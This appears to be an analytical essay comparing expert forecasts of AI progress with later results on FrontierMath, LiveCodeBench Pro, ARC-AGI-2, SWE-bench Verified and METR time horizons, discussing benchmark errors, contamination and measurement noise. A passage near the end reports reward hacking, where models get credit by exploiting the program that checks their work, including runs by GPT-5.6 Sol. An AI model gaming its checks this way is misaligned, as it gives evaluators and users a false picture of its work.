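The 87% and the 75% are not quite comparable. When Epoch AI first released FrontierMath, it estimated that 7% of the problems were faulty because of fatally ambiguous wording or a mistake in the answer key or checking software (*Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*). But in May 2026, Epoch reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it believed most of the flags were valid. The June update addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

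The corrections generally raised scores but left the ranking of models much the same, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The increase seems to have been large, since GPT-5.5 Pro had scored 40% on the old Tier 4, while the ordinary GPT-5.5 scored about 75% on the new one. Most of that difference must come from the corrections, unless the ordinary version is much better than Pro at this kind of mathematics.

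Epoch's way of finding the errors may have been biased. If the reviewers mainly looked at problems where AI answers disagreed with the key, they would have found the errors that lowered models' scores and missed the ones that raised them. Epoch promised a thorough human review of the flagged problems before it released new scores. That review should have kept it from "correcting" answers that were already right, but it wouldn't catch a wrong answer that nobody had flagged.

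The corrections also affect how FRI will settle the question. Under the rule Murphy and colleagues give, if Epoch changes the problems in any way other than by adding Tier 4, FRI will commission Epoch or a contractor to test the leading models on the benchmark as it stood in April 2025. If that is impossible, FRI will settle the question with advice from at least three outside experts. The rule is a sensible defence against a benchmark that gets easier or harder over time, but it works badly when the original benchmark was flawed.

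Tiers 1–3 had 300 problems before the update. Epoch AI corrected 123 of them and removed 5, so about 43% had something wrong with them. If every error caused the software to reject the right answer, a perfect mathematician would have scored 57%. If only a third of the problems had such an error, the perfect score would have been about 67%. The real maximum score may be higher, because a model can guess what an ambiguous problem was meant to ask, or make the same mistake as the problem's author. Still, applying the rule literally could keep the best score below 75% in 2030 however good AI becomes at mathematics.

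In the same post in which it recalled the 7% estimate, Epoch AI had estimated that models of GPT-5's generation could solve at most 70% of the uncorrected problems, even with many attempts and with a problem counted as solved if any model got it right. It described the assumptions behind this estimate as conservative. Many of the other 30% or more may have had no correct answer that the software would accept, rather than being too hard for the models.

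The panelists didn't know any of this. Their baseline came from a benchmark that its developer believed to be about 93% sound, and an expert who forecast 90% is unlikely to have meant to include problems with wrong answers in the key. Scores on the corrected problems are therefore closer to what most of them were trying to predict.

But if we measure the result on the corrected problems, we should measure the starting point on them too. Suppose that all of o4-mini's correct answers were to sound problems and that it would have done equally well on the others once Epoch had fixed them. Its score then rises from 19% to about 28% if a third of the problems were fatally flawed, or to 33% if 43% were. Panelists would presumably have made higher forecasts if they had seen a baseline of around 30%. The median forecast of 75% is 2.55 above the original 19% in log-odds, and adding the same amount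 to the corrected baselines gives a forecast of 84% to 86% for the end of 2030.

After this adjustment, Claude Fable 5 is still ahead of the forecast, but by one to three points instead of twelve, which is close to the margin of error. The adjustment is rough and assumes the experts would still have expected the same rate of progress. For GPT-5.5 Pro, the same method converts 52% to between 78% and 91%, which is at least consistent with another leading model's score of 87% on the corrected problems soon afterwards. Even if Claude Fable 5 had only tied the adjusted forecast, it would have done so more than four years early.

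### OpenAI's access and the risk of contamination

OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of the problems. For Tier 4, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI had 28 of the 48 private problems with their solutions, and that Epoch kept the other 20 to itself. A company that has the answers could train a model on them, on purpose or by accident, and the model's score would then partly measure memory, a problem called contamination. FRI's rules allow it to adjust or throw out a result if there is evidence that contamination raised the score substantially.

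This worry is less serious because OpenAI's models aren't the only ones with high scores. The 87% on Tiers 1–3 belongs to a model from Anthropic, which doesn't have this access. Claude Fable 5 also beat GPT-5.5 by 13 points on Tier 4, where OpenAI had more than half of the answers.

OpenAI's access doesn't explain GPT-6 Astra's Tier 4 score either. If Epoch has not shared more problems since, OpenAI had seen at most 28 of the 41 remaining private problems. That leaves at least 13 it had not seen, and Astra must have solved at least 12 of those, because it failed on only one problem in the whole tier.

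Contamination could happen in other ways. Epoch AI has published twelve of the problems, but it doesn't normally count these in its scores. A model with web access may also find a paper that contains the key step. Epoch allowed web searches in some of its Tier 4 tests because the problems themselves are not public and it permits models to look up mathematics papers.

### The amount of computation per problem

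The same model can get very different scores depending on how much computation it uses and what software surrounds it. In Epoch's first test of the public version of o3, in April 2025, the model scored about 10%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*, far below the 25% that OpenAI had announced. OpenAI had tested a different version of the model, and the set of problems had also changed.

The smaller o3-mini showed a similar gap. OpenAI had also announced a score of at least 25% for it, but Epoch's own test gave 11%, according to a commenter speaking for Epoch in the discussion of *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The commenter didn't know what had produced the higher score but suggested several possibilities, including extreme amounts of computation, extra tools and a majority vote over many attempts. Even a second attempt raised GPT-5 Pro's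 score on the Tier 4 problems, from 13% in a single run to 17% when counting problems solved in at least one of two runs.

Claude Fable 5's result doesn't depend on an unusual arrangement of this kind. Epoch tested the model with its standard software, as The Decoder notes, though at maximum reasoning effort. Some of the improvement since April 2025 may still come from models spending more computation on each problem. FRI's question sets no limit on cost, so a score achieved this way would still count. At least one panelist had considered this effect, writing in 2025 that o3 or o4-mini could perhaps already get "well over 30%" with enough computation.

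## Coding and abstract reasoning benchmarks

LEAP panelists expected much less progress on hard programming problems than on mathematics. The median expert predicted that the best model would score 14% on the hard part of the LiveCodeBench Pro benchmark in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025. However, the hard part had only 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five of them.

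### LiveCodeBench Pro

The benchmark tests competitive programming, in which contestants write short programs to solve precisely stated puzzles. Each program must give the right output on hidden test cases within strict time and memory limits. According to PPC Land's *New benchmark reveals AI coding limitations despite industry claims*, researchers from eight universities released the benchmark in June 2025 with 584 problems. The problems come from the contest website Codeforces and the main international student contests. The researchers add new problems every quarter so that models are less likely to have seen the solutions during training.

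*LiveCodeBench Pro*, which introduced a benchmark of competitive programming problems, found that the best model of mid-2025 solved 53% of the medium problems on its first attempt and none of the hard ones. Hard problems are those rated above 3000 on the Codeforces scale, which runs from about 800 for a novice to about 3800 for the best human contestants. Former Olympiad medallists reviewed the failed programs line by line and found that models did well when the difficulty was writing a long program correctly, but badly when a problem needed a subtle idea or had many special cases.

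LEAP panelists made their forecasts between 20 November and 20 December 2025. They disagreed widely, and a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by the end of 2030. FRI concludes from GPT-5.2's score that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025) is dated 11 December, so some panelists may have answered after the model came out, though they probably hadn't seen its score on this benchmark.

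### How much five problems can show

Each problem in a set of 15 is worth 6.7 percentage points. The median expert in effect predicted that the best model would solve two problems in 2026 and five by the end of 2030.

With only 15 problems, luck could have affected the score of 5 a lot. If the problems are a random sample of hard problems and the model has a fixed chance of solving a typical one, the exact 95% confidence interval for that chance is about 12% to 62%. The result is therefore compatible with both the level experts expected for 2026 and the level that only the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected for 2030.

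The question also uses the highest score on any quarterly set, which makes a high result more likely. A model with a true success rate of 14% has about a 5% chance of solving at least five of 15 problems (33%). But if developers tested such a model on 20 sets, one for each quarter from 2026 to 2030, it would have about a 62% chance of reaching 33% at least once. Testing several models on each set would raise the chance further. So the forecast for 2030 could easily have come true even if AI had stopped improving at the level forecast for 2026.

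This makes the score weaker evidence about ability, but the forecast was still too low, because panelists who took the rule into account should have given higher numbers. FRI is also right that the answer can no longer be below 33%, more than twice the median forecast for 2026.

A reader of FRI's post raised a different objection, that the jump in the best score overstates how much AI capabilities improved. When FRI asked the question, the four best models had each solved one of the 15 problems, but not all the same one. Together they had solved three, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the total.

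The forecast was about the best single model, whose score rose from one problem to five. The objection instead compares one model with the combined successes of four, which together had four attempts at each problem. It still has some force, since a user with access to all four models could already have solved three problems. But the count of two new problems assumes that GPT-5.2 solved all three of the old ones. If it missed any, AI systems have together solved more than five.

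GPT-5.2 may also have seen a few of the problems in training, though nothing shows that it did. It was tested on the set from the third quarter of 2025, which covers July to September. According to the blog post *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier*, its training data runs to August 2025, so the data could include the July problems and their solutions.

### Scores since GPT-5.2

A larger sample of hard problems would settle much of this, but later publications tend to report other parts of the benchmark. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) gives results for easy and medium problems only. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, solved 78.2% of LiveCodeBench Pro problems on average over eight runs, but doesn't separate the hard ones. Two earlier quarterly sets had 166 and 167 problems. If a set of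 that size typically includes 15 hard problems, a model could score 78% without solving any of them.

Ratings give an indirect estimate. Codesota's *LiveCodeBench Pro*, a page that collects published results, lists GPT-5 at 2176 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2887. On a rating scale of this kind, a contestant with rating r solves a problem of difficulty d with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((d − r)/400)).

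For a problem rated 3000, at the bottom of the hard range, this gives GPT-5 a less than 1% chance of solving it and Gemini 3.1 Pro a 34% chance. For a problem rated 3300, Gemini 3.1 Pro's chance falls to about 9%, so its expected score on a whole set of hard problems is probably below 33%. This suggests that GPT-5.2 may have been somewhat lucky. But Codesota's list isn't very reliable. It puts OpenAI's o3 more than a thousand points below the smaller o4-mini, which is hard to believe, and it omits GPT-5.2 and the strongest models released since the spring of 2026.

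Anyone with access to those models could run the missing test with Inspect Evals' *LiveCodeBench-Pro*, a free version of the benchmark that lets users choose the quarter and difficulty.

LEAP's forecast is about scores on LiveCodeBench Pro, which are sometimes confused with scores on the older LiveCodeBench. Claude Fable 5.1 led the older test with 90.52% in September 2026, according to Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench leaderboard* (2026), but that score can't be used to check the forecast. The older test takes its problems from other websites, and Vals AI has archived it.

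### The forecast for closed and open models

In its third wave, in autumn 2025, LEAP asked panelists to forecast the mean score of the best closed models and that of the best open-weight models on three benchmarks: FrontierMath, SWE-bench Verified and ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. People can use closed models only through the developer's service, while anyone can download the trained parameters of open-weight models.

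| Median expert forecast | Closed models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 35% | 20% |
| End of 2027 | 50% | 37% |
| End of 2030 | 70% | 53% |

Superforecasters gave similar answers. The public expected only 48% for closed models and 40% for open ones in 2030.

The experts expected a gap of 13 to 17 points throughout. Those who predicted a large gap often argued that the best results require expensive computing and private data. One wrote that open models had been 6 to 22 months behind. Those who predicted a small gap thought that open developers would copy the new methods, or that both kinds of model would score close to 100%, leaving no room for a gap.

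The mean uses the best score on each benchmark, and those scores can come from different models. The question refers to three benchmarks, but the starting values FRI gave panelists are means of four scores because FRI counted FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3 and Tier 4 separately. Mathematics therefore makes up half of the mean.

### ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2 consists of puzzles on grids of coloured squares. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver must then apply the rule to a new grid and get every square right. One puzzle might require moving shapes according to their colour, while another might use small symbols as instructions for changing larger shapes.

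The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, designed the puzzles to be easy for people and hard for AI. It tested them on volunteers without special training and kept only those that at least two people solved within two attempts. Because nearly every puzzle has its own rule, memorising facts or old solutions should help very little.

The best model scored about 3% in May 2025. By September, when FRI collected its starting values, xAI's Grok 4 had reached 16%. The best verified score was 92.5% in July 2026.

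A rise from 3% to 92.5% in 14 months is about 0.43 a month in log-odds, the scale used above for FrontierMath. That is more than three times the rate on FrontierMath between April and December 2025. One LEAP panelist, citing an Epoch AI article, had argued that scores on mathematics and software tests take a little over two years to rise from about 10% to about 90%. ARC-AGI-2 scores rose from 16% to above 90% in ten months.

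A rise this fast shows that later models have an ability that the models of 2025 lacked, at least for puzzles of this kind. Part of the improvement may not carry over to unfamiliar tasks, because developers can create any number of practice puzzles in the same format and train models on them. FRI's rules exclude systems built specially for the ARC Prize competition, but not general models trained this way.

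### Today's mean for closed models

The table compares the scores that FRI gave panelists with the latest scores for closed models. The two FrontierMath scores are on the corrected problems. The SWE-bench Verified score is the best as of the end of 2025, shortly before OpenAI called on developers to stop using the benchmark.

| Benchmark | Best open model, September 2025 | Best closed model, September 2025 | Best closed model, latest |
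|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | 2.1% | 24.8% | 87% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 0% | 8.3% | 97.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 65.4% | 70.8% | 80.9% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 1.3% | 16% | 92.5% |
| Mean | 17.2% | 30.0% | 89.5% |

The latest mean is (87 + 97.6 + 80.9 + 92.5) / 4 = 89.5%, almost 20 points above the experts' median forecast for the end of 2030. If several models are statistically tied for the best score on a benchmark, FRI averages their scores. Claude Fable 5's 88% on Tier 4 may count as tied with GPT-6 Astra's 97.6%, which would lower the mean to 88.3%.

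The choice of FrontierMath version matters much more. On the uncorrected problems, the best reported scores are 52% on Tiers 1–3 and 40% on Tier 4, for a mean of (52 + 40 + 80.9 + 92.5) / 4 = 66.4%, just below the forecast. That mean is probably too low, because the two FrontierMath scores are from GPT-5.5 Pro and stronger models have come out since. FRI's rules for this question also require using each benchmark's official leaderboard. Unlike the rules for the separate FrontierMath forecast, they don't require going back to the original problems. So closed models have probably passed the 2030 median, less than a year after panelists made the forecast.

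FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-2 account for nearly all of the increase. Experts had separately predicted 75% on FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3 by the end of 2030. If they also expected about 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a mean of 70% would leave an average of 60% for Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-2. The actual average of those two scores is already 95%. (This is only a rough reconstruction, because medians from different questions don't have to add up.)

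### The estimate for open models

It is much less clear whether open-weight models have reached the 53% forecast for them. Their four benchmark scores would have to total 212 points, and in September 2025 they totaled 68.8. SWE-bench Verified accounted for 65.4 of those points, so open models could already repair software almost as well as closed ones but could solve very few of the mathematics problems or puzzles.

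The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number, can be used to estimate roughly how far open-weight models are behind closed ones. Epoch AI scores DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model released in April 2026, at 149.7 and OpenAI's closed GPT-5.4 Pro at 157.9. The best closed model of August 2025, GPT-5, scored about 150, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. By this measure, open-weight models were about eight months behind in April 2026.

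If the same delay applied to LEAP's four benchmarks, the best open models' mean score in April 2026 would have been close to the best closed models' mean in September 2025, about 30%. By autumn 2026, it would be close to the closed models' mean at the start of the year, an estimated 51%, which is just short of the forecast of 53%. That estimate averages the closed models' scores of about 41% on Tiers 1–3, 31% on Tier 4 and 81% on SWE-bench Verified with a score of around 50% on ARC-AGI-2, which assumes a steady rise in log-odds between September 2025 and July 2026.

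This estimate could easily be wrong by ten points or more. Open models were unusually weak at FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-2 in 2025, so a general index may overstate their ability on these tests. But the corrected FrontierMath problems would raise their scores.

If the estimate is about right, the gap between open and closed models is now nearly 40 points, more than twice what the experts predicted for any of the three dates. But a gap in points is a poor measure of how far behind open models are, because an eight-month delay produces a very large gap when scores are climbing quickly and almost none once both kinds of model approach 100%. The panelists who expected saturation to close the gap could therefore still be right about 2030.

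### The flaws in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real bugs from public software projects. A model receives the code and a description of a bug, and gets credit if its fix passes tests it hasn't seen. The benchmark is called "Verified" because OpenAI hired programmers in 2024 to remove unclear problems and unfair tests from a larger collection.

That check missed many faulty problems. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark and said the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. The auditors examined 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, for example by requiring details that the problem description never mentioned. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen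 some of the problems during training. In September 2026, Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed".

OpenAI had some interest in this conclusion, since the 80.0% it had reported for GPT-5.2 was slightly below the record of 80.9%. But the finding about the training data also casts doubt on OpenAI's own scores, so keeping quiet about it would have been an easier way to look good.

Faulty tests lower scores, while memorization raises them, because a model that has memorized the original fix may pass even an unfair test. About 82 of the 138 audited problems had faulty tests, and those 82 make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark. If their tests rejected every solution worked out from the problem description, a perfect programmer would score at most 83.6%. The record at the end of 2025 was less than three points below that.

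Respondents to AI Digest's survey had predicted a score of 88% for the end of 2025, and Epoch AI describes the actual result as fairly close. To score 88%, a model would have had to pass at least 22 of the problems with faulty tests, which may have been possible because some of those tests may accept certain correct solutions. The forecast appears to have overestimated AI progress, but this may be partly because respondents overestimated the benchmark's quality.

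A model's score also depends on who runs the test. FRI's rules for the combined question use the benchmark's own leaderboard, but the best-known figures come from companies that test their models with their own software. *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier* notes that GPT-5.2 trailed its rivals by more on the official leaderboard than in the companies' figures.

None of this affects whether closed models have passed LEAP's combined forecast. The latest scores on the three tests other than SWE-bench Verified add up to 277.1. A mean of 70% across all four tests requires a total of 280, so the best closed model needs only 2.9% on SWE-bench Verified.

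### What to do with a forecast for a faulty test

A forecast for SWE-bench Verified alone would be much harder to use because, as with FrontierMath, scores on faulty and repaired tests aren't comparable. The best solution is to repair the tests and regrade the models' old answers. Because the answers are the same, the difference between the old and new grades shows how much the faults mattered. Forecasters' starting values could then be corrected in the same way.

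*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) fixed some grading faults in a newer software benchmark. In the old version, the grading software failed if a model had edited a file that the hidden tests also needed to change. This fault alone caused 44 failed runs across Claude Opus 5 and the open-weight model GLM-5.3, and the repaired software eliminated all of them.

After the repairs, the leading models solved about 99% of the 642 tasks. In December 2025, ten months earlier, OpenAI had reported 55.6% for GPT-5.2 on the public part of the original benchmark. The models, the tests and the software around the models all changed in between, so the increase of more than 40 points can't be attributed to better AI alone. Without regrading GPT-5.2's old answers, we can't tell how much each change contributed.

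## Eight-hour software tasks at 80% reliability

Benchmark scores no longer separate the leading models once they solve about 99% of the tasks. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit, instead estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person needs. In spring 2026, the median LEAP expert gave even odds that a model would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2030. By the time the survey closed, the best result was just over three hours. At the growth rates METR has measured, going from three hours to eight takes four to ten months, so AI has probably already reached eight hours on tasks of this kind. On real research work at OpenAI, though, a similar measure gives about 16 minutes.

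### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method, which starts with a varied set of tasks. The original tasks took people between one second and 16 hours to complete, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can check.

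METR then times people on the tasks. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, gives them roughly the same instructions and tools as the AI, and asks them to work as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. When METR has no reliable timings, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while testing the task.

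Next, the model attempts each task six times, using software that lets it run commands and see what happens. METR fits a logistic curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length. One way to write the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × log₂(h / t))),

where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%. In log-odds, the scale used above for FrontierMath, every doubling of a task's length lowers the model's chance of success by b. The 80% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 80%.

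When models succeed, they are usually several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours. A thousand one-hour problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because METR counts only work that people couldn't easily split among themselves.

### Why the 80% horizon is so much shorter

GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a LessWrong thread that quotes METR's report on the model. The 50% horizon was 5.5 times as long, a difference of 2.45 doublings. In log-odds, 50% is 0 and 80% is 1.39, so the slope b was 1.39 / 2.45, or about 0.57 per doubling of task length. A steeper curve would put the two horizons closer together.

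The curve is shallow partly because task length is an imperfect predictor of whether a model will succeed. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its success rate therefore reaches 80% only on tasks short enough that it consistently fails few of them.

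If the same ratio holds for later models, a model with an eight-hour horizon at 80% reliability would have a 50% horizon of about 44 hours. LEAP's threshold is therefore much harder to reach than an eight-hour horizon in METR's headline figures, which usually refer to 50% reliability.

### The slowdown in the panel's forecasts

LEAP asked about METR's benchmark in its eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Panelists forecast the best 80% horizon by the end of 2026 and the year a model would reach eight hours. The table's last two columns show how long the horizon would take to double, assuming steady growth within each period and that a model reaches eight hours in the middle of the forecast year.

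| Group | Median for end of 2026 | Median year for 8 hours | Doubling time during 2026 | Doubling time after 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | 7 months | 34 months |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | 7 months | 15 months |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 | 8 months | 7 years |

The experts and superforecasters expected the horizon to keep doubling about every seven months in 2026, which is METR's long-run trend. Both groups expected growth to slow after that, and the experts expected a severe slowdown. If the experts had extended their 2026 rate, they would have predicted that the horizon would reach eight hours in September 2027.

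The two forecasts could still be consistent. Their medians can come from different people, and a panelist who saw a fair chance of progress stalling for decades would give a late median date even while expecting fast progress in 2026. Panelists may also have doubted that METR could still measure such long horizons. But none of this obviously explains a fivefold drop in the rate of growth.

On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the model's 80% horizon as 3 hours 6 minutes, which was already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year and 18 minutes below the experts'. Panelists who answered before 8 May were starting from a record about half as long, a milder case of the outdated starting values that spoiled some earlier forecasts.

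### From three hours to eight

Going from 186 minutes to 480 takes log₂(480 / 186) ≈ 1.37 doublings. METR has reported different doubling times for different periods. The table counts forward from 8 May 2026.

| Doubling time | Trend | Time needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Models since 2024, in METR's January 2026 update | 4 months | Early September 2026 |
| 4 months | Possible faster trend in 2024 | 5.5 months | Late October 2026 |
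| 7 months | Models since 2019 | 9.6 months | Late February 2027 |

The first figure comes from METR (2026), which re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks. Even at the slowest of these rates, models would reach eight hours before the superforecasters' median year and about three years before the experts'. Reaching eight hours in mid-2030 would require each doubling to take three years. Naam, in an essay discussed below, puts Mythos Preview at 4 hours, one doubling short of eight.

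METR's doubling times are for 50% horizons, but it finds very similar trends at 80%. The published figures support this. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes in August 2025, and Mythos Preview's was 186 minutes nine months later, a rise of 2.9 doublings at about 95 days each. This comparison is a little rough because METR enlarged its task set in January 2026 and corrected a modelling mistake in March. According to a forum comment by tdko, the correction cut recent 50% horizons by 10–20% but slightly raised 80% horizons.

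Statistical evidence also gives reason not to assume that each doubling of task length is an equal increase in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Among tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

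Some of the fastest growth on METR's chart may therefore have been easier to achieve. The 50% horizon rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, almost entirely within the easy stretch. But the 80% horizon's rise from 25 to 186 minutes was almost entirely above that stretch. This makes the 95-day figure a better guide to the next 1.37 doublings than it would otherwise be, although it is based on only two models.

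Growth may also slow for economic reasons. *METR Time Horizons*, a post arguing that horizons now grow about tenfold a year, predicts that the pace will drop in 2026 or 2027. According to the post, companies have recently been scaling up reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success, from a small share of their computing budgets. Once that share is large, spending on reinforcement learning can't keep growing faster than the budget itself. If growth fell back to the threefold yearly rate seen before 2024, horizons would still go from three hours to eight in about ten months.

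### Whether models have reached eight hours

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's results for newer public models. METR had added tasks far longer than those in its earlier set, and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report. If the 80% horizon continued to double every four months or faster after May, it was already above eight hours when METR's update came out.

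A second estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index. Naam's November 2026 essay, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. Mythos Preview's successors would need about seven more points to reach eight hours. The index rises by roughly 15 points a year, so this would take five to six months, which again gives a date in October or November 2026.

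Naam also compares the horizons that this rule predicts with success on real work at two companies. He finds the predictions 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. His figures for real work are 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google, which implies predicted 80% horizons of almost nine hours and about six hours. Naam also reports a chart by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, who used Anthropic's internal capability index to estimate that the strongest available models can handle tasks of 30 to 40 hours. If that is a 50% horizon, GPT-5's ratio gives an 80% horizon of five and a half to seven and a half hours.

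All of these estimates are close to eight hours, and most put the crossing in autumn 2026. But they aren't independent, because each relies on the link between general ability and METR's older results. LEAP's question is about METR's own benchmark, so a conversion from an index can't settle it. It is safer to say that the best models had passed the panel's forecasts for the end of 2026. At a doubling time of seven months, a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes reaches 3.5 hours in about five weeks.

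A model may also reach eight hours without appearing on METR's chart. METR warns that its list is not a complete record of the most capable models. A full evaluation takes at least one or two weeks, and some notable releases, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, went months or longer without a published time horizon from METR.

### Too few long tasks

To measure a model's time horizon precisely, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. The tasks behind the original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). The January update increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

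Thirty-one tasks is still a small sample. A model with a true success rate of 80% on such tasks would typically solve from 20 to 29 of them. Running the model six times on each task doesn't narrow that range much if it always succeeds at some tasks and always fails at others.

The effect was already visible in February, when METR's 95% interval for the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that the interval was this wide because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy". When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it included a notice that values above 16 hours are unreliable.

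An 80% horizon of eight hours is below that limit but could still be hard to measure, because METR reads it off a curve whose slope depends on where the model starts to fail. With GPT-5's slope, a model that succeeds on 80% of eight-hour tasks would succeed on about 69% of 16-hour ones. Its 50% point would be well beyond the tasks in the January set, so METR would have few failures from which to estimate the slope. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post by a METR researcher, predicted this problem early in 2026. The researcher no longer found it plausible that agents would fail half the time on 24-hour tasks at the end of the year, but doubted that METR could create new tasks fast enough to measure those agents.

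Cheating makes the results even harder to interpret. A model can sometimes get credit by exploiting the program that checks its work, which researchers call reward hacking. METR looks for suspicious runs both automatically and by hand, and several people review them and decide whether to change the score. In June 2026, METR got three incompatible horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by scoring cheating in different ways, and it considered none of them robust.

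With so few long tasks, the choice of how to count cheating matters a lot. Suppose a model passes 25 of 31 long tasks but cheats on five of the 25. Its success rate is 81% if cheating counts as success, 65% if it counts as failure, and 77% if METR leaves those five tasks out. Only the first rate would meet an 80% standard. Counting cheating as failure seems right to anyone who wants to use the model for work, but a model that cheats on a task may have been able to do it honestly.

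### Errors in the human times

The human timings are another weak point. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR relies on a very small and biased sample of people. If those people were unusually slow, METR would overestimate the length of every task and therefore every model's time horizon.

METR treats each human time as exactly known and ignores failed human attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) drops both simplifications. If the timings were off by as much as two people typically differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Mythos Preview's horizon could then be anywhere from about 1 hour 20 minutes to 7 hours. Counting failed human attempts would raise horizons by 28–47%, because tasks that people often fail are harder than the average time of successful attempts suggests.

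The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, so Witkin's objection is a serious one to the horizon lengths but a much weaker one to the trend. ErnestScribbler notes one exception that the available data can't rule out. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true doubling time would differ from the measured one.

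Errors of this kind mostly don't affect the comparison with LEAP's forecast, because panelists were predicting METR's number, including any bias in it. But they matter to a reader who wants to know whether AI can do what an ordinary programmer does in a working day.

### Clean tests and real work

METR bases its eight hours on testers it compares to new hires or freelancers who have never seen the project. Someone who knows the code might finish in a tenth of the time, according to an estimate Naam cites. The tasks are also less messy than most jobs. They don't involve other people, mistakes rarely carry a penalty, and the work seldom requires saving money or another limited resource. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

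Its November update tested judgement more directly. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models heavily on tasks that a program can check, so it isn't surprising that progress is slower on tasks that no program can check.

Naam's evidence comes from work inside the AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often the company's agents completed research tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

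Naam estimates from OpenAI's data that the 80% horizon on this work is about 16 minutes, after raising the success rates to allow for unclear or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools. If we place the two October rates at the geometric midpoints of their ranges (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and draw METR's curve through them, the 50% horizon is about 2 hours 13 minutes and the 80% horizon is also about 16 minutes. The close match is partly luck, since our calculation doesn't include Naam's adjustments.

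The same calculation for March gives a 50% horizon of 51 minutes and an 80% horizon of 13 minutes. So the 50% horizon on OpenAI's work doubled about every five months, close to METR's trend, while the 80% horizon barely changed. This supports Naam's claim that the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening at 80% reliability.

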